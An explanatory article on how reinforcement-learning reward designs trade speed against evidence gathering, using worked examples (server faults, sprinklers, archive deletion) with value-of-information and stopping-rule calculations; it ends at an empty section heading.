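# Reward Designs That Favor Acting Early over Gathering Evidence First

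## How a reward can pay for speed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does, so the designer needs to know how to score a task but not how to do it. Each attempt at the task, from the first step to whatever ends it, is called an episode. During an episode, and often only at its end, the agent receives a reward, which is a number that the designer's rules assign to what happened. The agent's policy is the rule that chooses its next action based on what it has observed so far, usually with some randomness. Over many episodes, training adjusts the policy so that behavior that led to high rewards becomes more likely and behavior that led to low rewards becomes less likely.

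Scoring is harder when an agent can gather information before it acts. A trained agent learns to weigh what it might find out against how much reward it loses by waiting. The reward design determines the size of that loss, sometimes in ways the designer never considered.

At each moment of an episode, an agent may have some version of four options. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to change the date format in a settings file. If the agent edits the file at once and reports that the job is done, it commits, which means taking the action or giving the answer that ends the episode and fixes the payoff. If it first runs a test to see whether another program still expects the old format, it takes an evidence action, which is a step meant to learn something before committing, such as a search, a test or a question. If it asks the file's owner, it defers, which means handing the decision, or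 a question about it, to a person and waiting for the reply. If it stops and reports that it has not made the change, it abstains, which means ending the episode without an answer, for a payoff that the designer sets.

Many training setups offer only two of the four. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows a language model a conversation between a simulated doctor and a simulated patient. After each exchange, the model either lets the questions continue or ends them. When it ends them, a separate model names the illness.

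Whether an action commits the agent depends more on the task than on what the action looks like. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) includes a coding exercise in which the agent must read a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which one marks quotations, or whether to skip a header row. A unit test reveals one of these facts. Running the loading code also gathers evidence, because the agent can learn from an error message and try again, and only the final answer commits it. If the same agent were working on a company's live database, running the code might well be the commitment.

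### The forms of time pressure

A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right does not penalize delay. The delay penalty is the amount of reward the schedule takes away, in any form, when the agent takes one more step before committing. In the table, R is the reward the answer would earn with no time pressure, and t is the number of steps the agent takes before it commits.

| Form | Rule |
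|---|---|
| Discount factor (γ, between 0 and 1) | γ^t × R |
| Step cost (c) | R − c × t |
| Deadline (D) | R if t ≤ D, otherwise 0 |
| Larger prize in an early window (bonus B, window W) | R + B if t ≤ W, otherwise R |
| Prize for the first to commit | R if no rival has committed earlier, otherwise 0 |
| Score that accrues while a forecast stands | Average over the question's whole life of the standing forecast's score, counting 0 before the first forecast |

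Discount factors are common in work on language-model agents. Liu and colleagues multiply the final reward by γ^t. Ding and colleagues use one discount for each unit test and another for each run of the code, so one can reduce the reward more than the other. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a web-research agent of the same name. In a correct run of T steps, step i receives r × γ^(T − i), where r is the reward for the outcome, so early steps receive more in a shorter correct run than in a longer one. The finished agent still averaged 23 reasoning steps and more than 200 web pages per task, so discounting does not necessarily make an agent hasty.

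The agent in *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) builds proofs in Tamarin, a tool for checking security protocols, and loses 1 unit of reward for every proof step. Slow calls to Tamarin reduce the reward further, and a call that succeeds only after exceeding its first time limit also incurs a fixed penalty.

Contests often mix the forms. AIxCC is a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA between automated systems that find and repair software flaws. Its *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) combines a hard deadline with a multiplier that falls linearly: 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time). A working patch is therefore worth 6 points at the opening, 4.5 halfway through and 3 at the close. A patch that fails earns nothing, however early it arrives, so this is a gated speed bonus, a reward for speed given only if the final answer is right. Most kinds of failed submission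 also lower an accuracy multiplier, 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. This penalty is mild, since a team that is wrong half the time keeps about 94% of its points.

Forecasting is an unusual case because forecasters can usually revise their forecasts, so an early forecast is not a commitment and does not end the search for evidence. The platform Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole life of a question and counts the days before the first forecast as 0. Anyone who expects to score above 0 therefore does best to start at once, as Metaculus advises. In a five-day example from its *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster gives no forecast on the first day, 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The question resolves Yes, and the daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27.

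Metaculus also has a version of the early window. On many tournament questions, it hides the crowd's forecast at first so that nobody can copy it. It can count that hidden period as half or all of a forecaster's coverage, which is the share of the question's lifetime during which they had a forecast standing. By contrast, its "spot" scores count only the forecast standing at one set moment.

When only the first agent to commit wins the reward, how much an agent loses by waiting depends on how close its rivals are to committing, so the agent cannot calculate that loss from the reward schedule.

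### Why designers add it

The most obvious reason to reward speed is to save money. Ding and colleagues point out that model fees, waiting time and the burden on the user all grow with every extra step. A research agent that opens another hundred pages to confirm an answer it already has spends more money and keeps someone waiting longer.

Rewarding speed also discourages stalling. A search for a proof can loop or follow a path that never finishes. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* applies a penalty of 1 per step, which turns any such path into a large loss without anyone having to detect the loop. Liu and colleagues add a reason that is easier to overlook, which is that extra material can make a language model's answer worse because the model may base its answer on something irrelevant in a long text.

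In some tasks, hazards appear while an agent is still reasoning, as *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) points out, yet ordinary training freezes the world until the agent moves. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this omission in the arcade games Frogger and Snake. Their real-time version advances the game each time the model has produced a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes), whether or not it has chosen a move. A model trained on the frozen games lost at least 97% of its reward at high time pressure. A model they trained to move without any reasoning kept up with the pace but earned little at any speed. Leaving time out of the reward therefore amounts to setting the penalty for delay at zero, which is too low when the cars in Frogger keep moving while the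 model reasons.

### When acting on weak evidence is right

To say that a delay price is too low or too high, one needs the true cost of delay to compare it with. Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, define it as the expected cost of delayed action, or ECDA:

ECDA = max_A Σ_H u(A, H, now) p(H | E) − max_A Σ_H u(A, H, t) p(H | E)

Here u is the value of taking action A at the given time when the state of the world is H, and p(H | E) is the probability of that state given the evidence E. The left half is the expected value of the best action now, and the right half is the expected value of the best action at a later time t. Both halves use the same beliefs, so the measure leaves out anything the agent might learn while it waits. This makes it natural to compare the measure with the value of information, which is the rise in expected payoff from seeing a piece of evidence before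 choosing.

In a hypothetical case, an agent that controls the sprinklers in a storeroom must choose between flooding the room now and checking for fire first. Given a faint smoke reading, the chance of fire is 20%. If there is a fire, flooding now saves goods worth 100. If there is none, the water ruins goods worth 10. Flooding now is therefore worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12 on average. A camera check would show for certain whether there is a fire, but it takes a minute.

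Suppose a fire would spread so fast that after a minute the sprinklers would save only 50. Checking first is then worth 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the agent should flood the room immediately, even though the alarm is probably false. If a fire would spread slowly enough for the sprinklers to still save 90, checking first is worth 0.2 × 90 = 18. The camera adds 8 in both cases, because it gives an 80% chance of sparing goods worth 10, but the expected loss from delay is 10 for the fast fire and 2 for the slow one.

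Waiting also raises how sure the agent needs to be before it acts. At the start, flooding beats doing nothing once the chance of fire passes 10/110, or about 9%. When only 50 is left to save, the threshold is 10/60, or about 17%. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) works out how the probability needed to justify a response rises as delay reduces the value of the right response.

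Horvitz and Seiver distinguish urgency, where the loss grows steadily with delay, from a deadline, where delay causes little or no loss until some moment and then a great deal. Often nobody knows when the deadline falls, so the best one can do is assign a probability to each possible time. Their main example is trauma care, in which a patient may be bleeding into the abdomen while a paramedic decides where to send the ambulance. In such emergencies, they argue, the outcome depends heavily on the first corrective actions and rather little on collecting more information along the way.

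Premature commitment means committing when more evidence would have been worth the actual harm of waiting for it. With the same smoke reading, flooding the storeroom at once is premature if the fire is the slow one but justified if it is the fast one. The test is based on the information the agent had when it acted, so a lucky guess can be premature, and an agent that checked everything worth checking did not commit too soon, even if its answer was wrong.

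### Two causes of committing too soon

The first cause of premature commitment is a delay price above the true cost of delay. Because the definition uses the true cost, an agent can collect the highest reward available and still commit prematurely. For example, if the fire is the slow one and the designer of the sprinkler agent halves the reward for each minute of delay, checking earns 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 and flooding earns 12. The agent learns to flood at once, which is correct given its reward, but each such decision loses 6 on average.

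It is easy to design a reward that discourages gathering evidence even when the evidence improves accuracy. In another of their tasks, Ding and colleagues let a model answer factual questions either from memory or after one lookup, and multiplied the reward for a correct answer after a lookup by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. Always looking things up raised accuracy from 22.6% to 57.8% but lowered the average reward from 0.226 to 0.213. Ding and colleagues chose those factors to study behavior under a range of penalties. But in a product where a lookup takes a second and costs next to nothing, the same factors would favor wrong answers that the agent could easily have avoided.

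The second cause is training that fails to find the best policy for the given reward. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four cups, one of which hides a red cylinder. The agent has lifted two cups without finding it. If it guesses now, it will be right half the time. If it lifts a third cup, it will know where the cylinder is and can answer correctly one step later. The reward for a correct answer after t steps is e^(−λt/T), where T is the step limit and λ sets the strength of the discount. A wrong answer or no answer earns 0. Lifting the third cup therefore has a higher expected reward than guessing unless one more step cuts the reward by more than half, and the discount for one step is small.

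The reward favors gathering more evidence, but the models guessed anyway. On games of this kind, untrained models gave 64 to 97% of their answers when the most likely answer still had a probability below 95% on the evidence they had seen. This fixed threshold doesn't weigh the benefit of another step against its penalty, but it is probably a fair stand-in because the penalty is so small. Training on the reward for the final outcome did not help. Averaged over three models and three sets of tasks, accuracy was 1 point below that of the untrained models after one standard training method and 5 points below after another. A far better policy was possible, since a program that acted on the exact probabilities solved 97.5% of the games.

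Sin and colleagues blame how the reward is assigned to individual steps. A lucky guess earns the same reward as an answer supported by evidence. When a training method credits every step of an episode with the episode's result, two sensible lifts of a cup gain or lose credit depending on whether the final guess was right. The explanation is plausible, but the models were small and training ran for at most 50 updates, so longer training might narrow the gap.

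This sort of failure can also lead an agent to gather too much evidence. When Ding and colleagues trained an agent on their data-file task, it learned to always run a unit test before its first attempt at the code, even when a test carried a larger penalty than running the code. Its average reward was 0.259, compared with 0.268 for an agent that also received estimated probabilities for the file's layout.

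These causes need different fixes. Reducing the penalty for delay would do little to help the models that guessed at cups, because the penalty was already small. Better training would only teach the sprinkler agent with the slow fire the wrong stopping point more reliably.

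## Calculating when more evidence is worth the delay

To tell whether an agent acts too early because of an excessive delay penalty or poor training, a designer has to know when an ideal agent would stop gathering evidence, first under the reward as written and then under a penalty that matches the actual harm of delay. Both calculations use the same method, and a small example shows most of its difficulties.

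An agent must report which of two servers, A or B, caused a fault. Initially, both are equally likely. Each check of the logs points to the server that caused the fault 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time, and errors are independent across checks. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct report and 0 for an incorrect one.

### What a look is worth

Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, gave the value of information its formal definition in 1966. If a piece of evidence can have the results E_1, E_2 and so on, then

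VOI = Σ_k P(E_k) max_A Σ_H u(A, H) p(H | E_k) − max_A Σ_H u(A, H) p(H)

where u(A, H) is the payoff of action A when hypothesis H is true. In the first half, the choice of the best action sits inside the sum because the agent chooses after it has seen the result. In the second half, it must choose one action for all results.

Without a look, the agent names a server at random and is right half the time. A look is equally likely to point to A or B, and an agent that names the server it points to is right 70% of the time. The value of one look is therefore 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

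A look has value only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose the agent is already 90% sure that A is guilty. A look pointing to B would lower that to about 79%, but the agent would still name A. Since it would name A after either result, this one look is worth nothing.

### Free evidence and Good's theorem

Under fairly ordinary assumptions, the value of information can be zero but not negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, but *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that others preceded him. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage gave a proof in 1954.

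For the proof, let f(A, k) be the probability of result k times the expected payoff of action A once the agent has seen that result. An agent that acts now must pick a single action, and its expected payoff is the sum of f(A, k) over all results. Let A* be the action that maximizes this sum. An agent that looks first can pick a different action for each result, and each pick is at least as good as A* because A* is still available. Its expected payoff, summed over all results, is therefore at least as high as that of the agent that acts now. The two payoffs are equal only if one action is best whatever the result.

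Ahmed and Salow use a comparison with taxes in *Don't Look Now*. If a government wants to maximize total income, a single national tax regime can never do better than giving each state the regime that suits it best, since every state does at least as well that way.

A first look at the server logs is worth having on average, even though it misleads the agent 30% of the time.

Good's theorem shows that, under certain premises, gathering free evidence never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility. When those premises hold, the only good reason to stop while more evidence could still change the answer is the penalty for delay. The premises do not always hold, and some of the failures matter for trained agents.

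Ahmed and Salow point out that evidence is free only if gathering it takes no money or time and forgoes no opportunity. Gathering it must also leave the payoffs unchanged. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who must choose between a crime novel and a biography and could first find out who the villain is. The information is true and takes nothing to obtain, but it spoils the novel. A security agent has the same problem if its scan alerts an intruder.

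The proof also assumes that the agent is certain it will respond to the evidence correctly, by updating its beliefs as probability theory prescribes. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent with some doubt about this may be right to refuse free and relevant information, even if it would have responded correctly. The doubt is realistic for language models because irrelevant text can make their answers worse, as Liu and colleagues noted. Suppose the agent in the server example is 70% sure and could open one more page that has no bearing on the fault. If there is a 10% chance that the page will confuse it into guessing at random, opening it lowers the expected payoff from 0.7 to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68.

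Ahmed and Salow add a case in which the agent cannot tell exactly what it has learned. A clock has one hand and 60 unmarked positions, and a glance narrows the hand down to three neighboring positions. A bet on odd costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the hand is at an odd-numbered position, and a bet on even has the same terms. Before looking, the agent's best choice is to refuse both. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the agent bets on even and loses. The agent picks the losing bet in this way at every position. Philosophers dispute whether perception can work like this. An agent trained on the results of many such glances would probably learn to reverse its bets, so the case seems to be a bigger problem for agents that calculate from a fixed model than for agents that learn from reward.

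Many people violate the remaining premise, that the agent maximizes expected payoff. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Ahmed and Salow show that someone with these preferences can have reason to avoid free information about the lottery draw, because it may lead them to choose an option they now reject. Standard training methods maximize average reward, so this problem applies mostly to people.

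### Four thresholds

If the server example includes a discount factor γ, an agent that looks once and then commits has an expected reward of 0.7γ, and one that commits at once has 0.5. Looking first is better if γ is above 5/7, or about 0.714. With a step penalty c instead, looking first is better if 0.7 − c > 0.5, so c must be below 0.2, the value of the look.

The discount threshold is an instance of a general rule that waiting is worthwhile while the reward grows faster than the discount shrinks it. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) traces this rule through biology, economics and machine learning. Here, one look raises the expected reward by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.7, so waiting is worthwhile unless the discount multiplies the reward by less than 1/1.4, or 0.714 as before.

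The decision after the first look is harder. Say the look pointed to A, so the agent is 70% sure of A. There are two things a second look can do:

- It points to A again, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The agent is then 0.49/0.58, or about 84.5%, sure of A.
- It points to B, with probability 0.42. The evidence cancels out and the agent is back at 50%.

If the agent continues after the first look, a sensible plan is to name A if the second look agrees, and otherwise to take a third look and follow it. There is a 0.49 probability that the second look agrees and A is at fault, and a 0.42 × 0.7 = 0.294 probability that the first two looks disagree and the third is right. The plan therefore names the right server 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% for stopping after one look.

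With a discount factor, the 0.49 arrives one step later and the 0.294 two steps later. Going on pays if

0.49γ + 0.294γ² > 0.7

and solving the quadratic gives γ above about 0.92. With a step cost, the agent pays for one look for certain and for another with probability 0.42, or 1.42 looks on average. Going on pays if 0.784 − 1.42c > 0.7, so c must be below 0.084/1.42, or about 0.059. What the agent paid for the first look is gone either way and plays no part.

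Allowing more looks would not change these two thresholds. Whenever one server is ahead by one look, an agent exactly at the threshold is indifferent between stopping and continuing, so the option to continue adds no value.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the ideal agent makes one observation and commits with a 30% chance of being wrong. This is the right choice if delay really does multiply the value of the outcome by 0.9 per step, but if the true factor is 0.99, the designer's choice of reward has made the agent commit too early.

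### The one-step planning trap

An agent might value evidence by assuming it must commit after one more look. Suppose it is 70% sure after its first look. It will name the same server if the second look agrees, and may as well do so if the second look disagrees, since it will then be at 50%. Its accuracy after a second look is therefore 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.70, the same as before.

So this agent stops after one look whenever the delay penalty is above zero. With a penalty of 0.02 per step, it earns 0.7 − 0.02 = 0.68, while the best policy earns about 0.80. The second look is valuable only because it can lead to a third, which a planner with a one-step horizon doesn't take into account.

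A designer can make the same mistake by testing only one extra look and concluding that more evidence does not help. Raising the agent's limit from one look to two would leave accuracy at 70%, but a limit of three would raise it to 78.4%, and a limit of five to 83.7%.

One-step planning is common because the full calculation quickly becomes too large. Tolpin and Shimony (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, used it to choose settings for industrial imaging machines. Their planner almost never measured a highly uncertain option, even when that option was likely to prove best after enough measurements. They reproduce the problem with a very noisy instrument and two items, one of known value and one uncertain. The first measurement does not seem worth taking, so the planner stops before measuring anything. Yet the gain from each additional measurement rises until the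 third, then falls.

Their remedy, "blinkered" planning, is to work out how many measurements of a single item would give the best value after costs, take only the first, and then plan again. In simulations with two items and at most five measurements, blinkered planning did better than one-step planning in 15 of 16 combinations of noise and cost, and tied in the other. The largest average gain was about 0.30 out of a possible 0.5. With four items and ten measurements, it did slightly worse in two combinations and usually much better in the rest.

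In the server example, a blinkered agent that has looked once would compare stopping with taking two more looks and then committing. Two more looks raise accuracy by 0.084, so the agent continues if each look reduces the reward by less than 0.042. The true threshold is 0.059. The agent avoids most of the trap but still undervalues evidence a little, because its plan ignores the chance to skip the third look when the second agrees with the first.

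Economists have studied why a small amount of evidence can be worthless since Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described the pattern in 1984. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains that when an agent clearly prefers one action, evidence too weak to change that preference has no value. Whitmeyer also shows that this depends on the form of the evidence. The first small amount has some value if the agent can get evidence in whatever form best suits its decision, but it is almost always worthless if the evidence comes in the least useful form.

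In the server example, suppose the agent that is 70% sure has a different evidence action, one that reveals the guilty server 10% of the time and otherwise shows nothing. Using it once raises the agent's accuracy to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73. A one-step planner would therefore use this action if the step penalty were below 0.03, although it would refuse another look at the logs however small the penalty. A designer who can't give an agent a longer planning horizon may be able to give it evidence actions that sometimes reveal the answer outright.

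*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (2010) considers an agent with a fixed budget of measurements for choosing among many alternatives that look identical. The agent often does better to ignore some alternatives completely than to spread the measurements evenly, because a little evidence about each one may not change its choice.

### How sure to be before committing

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to decide, after each observation, whether to stop. For a single decision maker, as Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, summarizes it, the best rule has fixed cutoffs: gather evidence while the belief is in a middle range, and act once it becomes extreme enough in either direction. (A rival who may act first changes this, and so does a payoff for abstaining. Later sections take up both.)

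Wald's sequential test keeps a running ratio of how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. In the server example, each look multiplies the odds on the server it points to by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. A look in the other direction cancels this, so the agent only has to track the lead, which is how many more looks have pointed to one server than to the other. With a lead of k, the odds on the leading server are (7/3)^k to 1. The test then amounts to choosing a lead and looking until one server reaches it.

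A larger lead makes the agent more accurate but takes longer to reach. On average, each look moves the count 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 toward the guilty server. If the agent stops at lead k and is right with probability a, the average final count in favor of the guilty server is ka − k(1 − a) = k(2a − 1). Dividing this by 0.4 gives the average number of looks. For a lead of two, this is 2 × 0.69/0.4, or about 3.4 looks.

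Going from a lead of one to two raises accuracy by 0.145 and takes 2.45 more looks on average. This is a gain of 0.059 per look, the same threshold as before. Repeating the calculation for larger leads, and its equivalent for a discount factor, gives the whole policy.

| Lead needed to commit | Chance of being right | Average looks | Best if the step cost is | Best if γ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
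| 0 | 50% | 0 | above 0.2 | below 0.714 |
| 1 | 70% | 1 | 0.059 to 0.2 | 0.714 to 0.920 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 | 0.028 to 0.059 | 0.920 to 0.967 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 | 0.014 to 0.028 | 0.967 to 0.985 |
| 4 or more | 96.7% or more | 9.3 or more | below 0.014 | above 0.985 |

As the penalty for delay rises, the agent should commit on weaker evidence. The discount column shows that small changes near 1 have a large effect: lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the ideal agent's chance of error when it commits from less than 4% to more than 15%.

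For a task with more hypotheses, unequal payoffs or several kinds of evidence, counting leads is no longer enough. The general method is to compute a value V for every state of belief b:

V(b) = max{ best expected payoff from committing at b, γ × E[V(b′)] − c }

Here b′ is the belief after the next piece of evidence, and E averages over its possible results. Setting γ to 1 or c to 0 removes the corresponding delay penalty. The agent should keep gathering evidence wherever the second term is larger. The equation avoids the one-step trap because V on the right includes the value of any further evidence the agent might gather. Starting from a rough guess for V and applying the equation repeatedly brings the values closer to the true ones.

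In practice, the assumption most likely to fail is that looks err independently. If a second search returns pages copied from the same mistaken source as the first, an agent that treats it as another independent look with 70% accuracy will become far surer than it should be. It will then commit too soon even though its stopping rule is correct.

### Commitments that cannot be undone

In the server example, committing ends the episode, so every threshold already accounts for the agent being unable to change its answer. In other settings, actions differ in how easily they can be reversed, and a reward that doesn't reflect this difference will assign the wrong value to waiting.

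In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this problem for the development of wild land, and Claude Henry independently analyzed it for irreversible investments in general. They found that the chance to learn more later makes waiting more valuable. Economists call this added value quasi-option value. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and the agent will learn something by waiting.

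Suppose an agent that manages a company's storage can delete an old archive. Keeping the archive costs 5 a month and it expires in two months, so deleting it now saves 10 and deleting it in a month saves 5. There is a 20% chance that an auditor will need the archive in the second month, and if the agent has deleted it by then, the company loses 40. The company will hear at the end of the first month whether the auditor is coming.

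Deleting the archive now saves 10 but has a 20% chance of losing 40 if an auditor comes, so it is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 on average. Keeping the archive until it expires is worth 0, so an agent that compares only these two options will delete it. But if the agent waits a month, it will know whether an auditor is coming and can delete the archive only if none is. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 on average, which is 2 more than deleting now, even though the agent gives up a certain saving of 5 in the first month.

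The quasi-option value in this case is 4, because keeping the archive for the first month is worth 4 with the news and 0 without it. Without the news, the agent would also keep the archive in the second month, since deleting it blindly would save 5 and risk an average loss of 8. The value of information is only 2, because an agent without the news would have deleted the archive immediately and earned 2. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the two quantities differ in general and that one bounds the other for all-or-nothing choices like this one. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses how quasi-option value relates to the option value used in investment theory. To set a delay penalty, the designer needs to know the advantage of waiting over the best immediate action, which is 2 here.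 If the penalty for waiting a month is more than 2, the agent will delete the archive now.

Being able to undo the deletion changes the answer. If the company could restore the archive from a backup for 5, deleting it now would save 10 when no auditor comes. When one does, the agent would save 5 in the first month, spend 5 to restore the archive and then pay for storage as usual, saving nothing overall. Deleting now would be worth 8 on average, so waiting would be a mistake.

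Training can fail in a more basic way if the episode ends when the agent deletes the archive and the reward counts only the storage freed. The reward then never includes the loss of 40, so adjusting the delay penalty can't teach the agent about that loss. The designer has to extend the episode until the harm would appear, or subtract the expected harm from the reward when the agent acts.

### Estimating the true cost of delay

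All of these calculations need a figure for the loss caused by delay. There is no standard procedure for finding one, but a designer can split the loss into parts and measure each separately. Tannira and Bettencourt list several sources of loss, including hazards that may take the reward away, rewards that perish, and other opportunities an agent gives up while it waits.

Hazards convert most directly into a discount factor, which can stand for the probability that the opportunity is still there after one more step. If records show that 3% of customers hang up during each minute an agent spends checking, the hazard alone gives γ = 0.97 per minute. If the answer also loses 2% of its value each minute, the two factors multiply to about 0.95. In the server example, adding that 2% decay would lower the best lead from three to two.

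A step cost is a better way to model money spent on each step, provided it is in the same units as the payoff. If a log search costs 10 cents and naming the right server saves $5, then the step cost as a fraction of the payoff is c = 0.02. Time is harder to value, because its value depends on what else the agent or the waiting person would have done with it. Delay loses nothing if the agent's queue is empty and nobody is waiting, but when the queue is full, each minute loses whatever the agent would otherwise have earned in it.

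Suppose faults like the one in the example keep arriving indefinitely, each look takes a minute, and each new fault takes 20 minutes to set up. An agent that waits for a lead of two is right 84.5% of the time and spends 23.4 minutes per fault, so its average reward is 0.036 per minute. The average is 0.033 with a lead of one and 0.035 with a lead of three. Each minute of delay therefore forgoes about 0.036 in reward, which falls in the range where the table also recommends a lead of two. If setup took only 10 minutes, the forgone reward would rise to 0.064 per minute and the agent should commit after one look.

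A fixed discount factor is a poor fit when the hazard rate is unknown. Suppose an opportunity is equally likely to have a 1% or a 20% chance of disappearing at each step. The chance of losing it on the first step is 10.5%. If it is still there after ten steps, the low rate has become much more likely, and the chance of losing it on the next step is only about 3%. Tannira and Bettencourt show that averaging over uncertain hazards produces a discount rate that falls with time. A designer who set γ using the first step's figure would discount later steps far too heavily.

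Copying the pace of experienced people is not a reliable substitute for this calculation, because how long people wait depends on both the harm they expect from delay and what they expect to gain from it. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that an observer can't tell slower growth in the reward from faster discounting. An expert who always names a server after one look might face a step cost of 0.06 or 0.19, and an expert with better logs might stop after one look because one is enough. Tannira and Bettencourt recommend measuring how the reward grows separately from the hazards. For a designer, that means recording how much each extra step improves accuracy as well as how often delay does harm.

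The estimate of the step cost does not have to be exact. In the server example, if the true step cost is 0.055 and the designer sets it at 0.065, the agent will commit after one look when it should have waited for a lead of two. This loses only about 0.01 per fault at the true cost. If the true cost is 0.03 and the designer sets it at 0.06, the agent makes the same mistake but loses about 0.07 per fault, roughly a tenth of what it could have earned.

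## Choosing how time enters the reward

A designer who has estimated how much harm delay does still has to choose how to penalize it. Two schedules can penalize the first step equally and still train different behavior. For an agent that is sure of a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a step penalty of 0.1 both take away 0.1 on the first step. On the tenth step, the discount takes away only about 0.04, while the step penalty still takes away 0.1. If the agent has only a 20% chance of being right, the first step lowers its expected reward by 0.02 under the discount but by 0.1 under the step penalty.

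| Form | Suits a delay that | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | may lose the whole opportunity at any step | Shrinks penalties as well as prizes |
| Step cost | uses up money or working time at a steady rate | Can make failing quickly the best policy |
| Deadline | does no harm until a known moment | Puts no pressure on the agent before that moment |
| Gated speed bonus | matters only if the answer is right | Gives no reason to abandon a hopeless attempt |
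| Larger prize in an early window | does most of its harm at one point | Draws guesses into the window |

A deadline works as intended only if the agent can tell how much time is left. Otherwise, the agent has to act as if time could run out at any step. People who train language models often impose a deadline without thinking of it as time pressure when they cap the length of a response. *DLER* (2025) classes this cap as a length penalty because a response that exceeds it earns zero reward.

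### Discounting as a risk of losing the episode

A discount factor can stand for the chance that an opportunity survives one more step, as in the example of customers hanging up. In the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, Gao (2021) interprets a factor of 0.9 as a 10% chance of never reaching the next step.

The discount factor is easier to choose if you think of it as setting the risk that the episode ends at each step. With a factor of 0.9, the average episode would end after 10 steps, and with 0.99, after 100.

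This reading works when the risk is about the same at every step, the agent can't change it, and losing the opportunity leaves the agent with zero reward. The last condition is easy to overlook. If each step carries a 1% risk of losing a prize worth 10, the expected loss per step is 0.1, which a discount factor of 0.99 captures. But if losing the opportunity also does harm worth 40, the expected loss is 0.5, and discounting the prize alone still accounts for only 0.1.

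Discounting instead encourages too much delay when the agent expects a negative payoff. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 5, and the agent is 70% confident in its answer. Its expected payoff is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting one step improves this to −0.72, so the agent does best by stalling until the episode ends. Tannira and Bettencourt describe the same pattern in debt, where someone who discounts the future faster than a loss grows will postpone the loss forever. Stalling makes sense only if the end of the episode would actually cancel the penalty.

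### When failing fast is the best policy

A penalty for each step has a different flaw, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence illustrates with a robot on a grid of three rows and four columns. One square is a wall. One exit gives a reward of +1, and the exit next to it gives −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise.

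Gao describes how the best policy changes with the penalty per step. At 0.04, the robot takes a longer route to avoid the bad exit. Between about 0.09 and 0.43, it takes the shortest route to the good exit despite the risk of slipping into the bad one. Above about 1.63, it generally heads for the nearest exit, even if that exit is worth −1.

This result holds even if the robot never slips. If the robot is three steps from the good exit and one step from the bad one, the good exit is worth 1 − 3c and the bad one −1 − c, so the bad exit is better once c exceeds 1. A discount factor alone could not have this effect, because after any delay the good exit would still be worth more than zero and the bad exit less than zero.

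A penalty on each step can lead an agent to submit a worthless answer to avoid taking more steps. Suppose the agent needs ten more steps to have a 60% chance of being right, a right answer earns 1, and each step is penalized by c. The expected reward for continuing is 0.6 − 10c, so if c is above 0.06, the agent does better to submit any answer immediately. Giving up may be right if the penalty reflects the real downside of each step, though it would be better for the agent to admit that it has no answer. Giving up is wrong if the bad answer does harm that the reward leaves out, for instance because someone acts on it.

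In *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) train robots on demonstrations from people whose controls, such as a joystick, prevent them from showing the fastest way to do a task. They argue that where failure ends the episode, adding a time penalty to make the robot faster may teach it to fail quickly, a problem they call "early termination bias".

Their experiment doesn't test that prediction, because they counted failed attempts in the maze as lasting until the time limit. It does show that a time penalty may not save time. Without one, the comparison method needed 112 steps on average. Penalties of 0.001 and 0.01 left the average almost unchanged, at 112 and 111, and a penalty of 0.1 raised it to 119. Li and colleagues suggest that a large penalty can outweigh the rest of the reward, which in their setup keeps changing as the robot learns.

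### Bonuses that depend on a right answer

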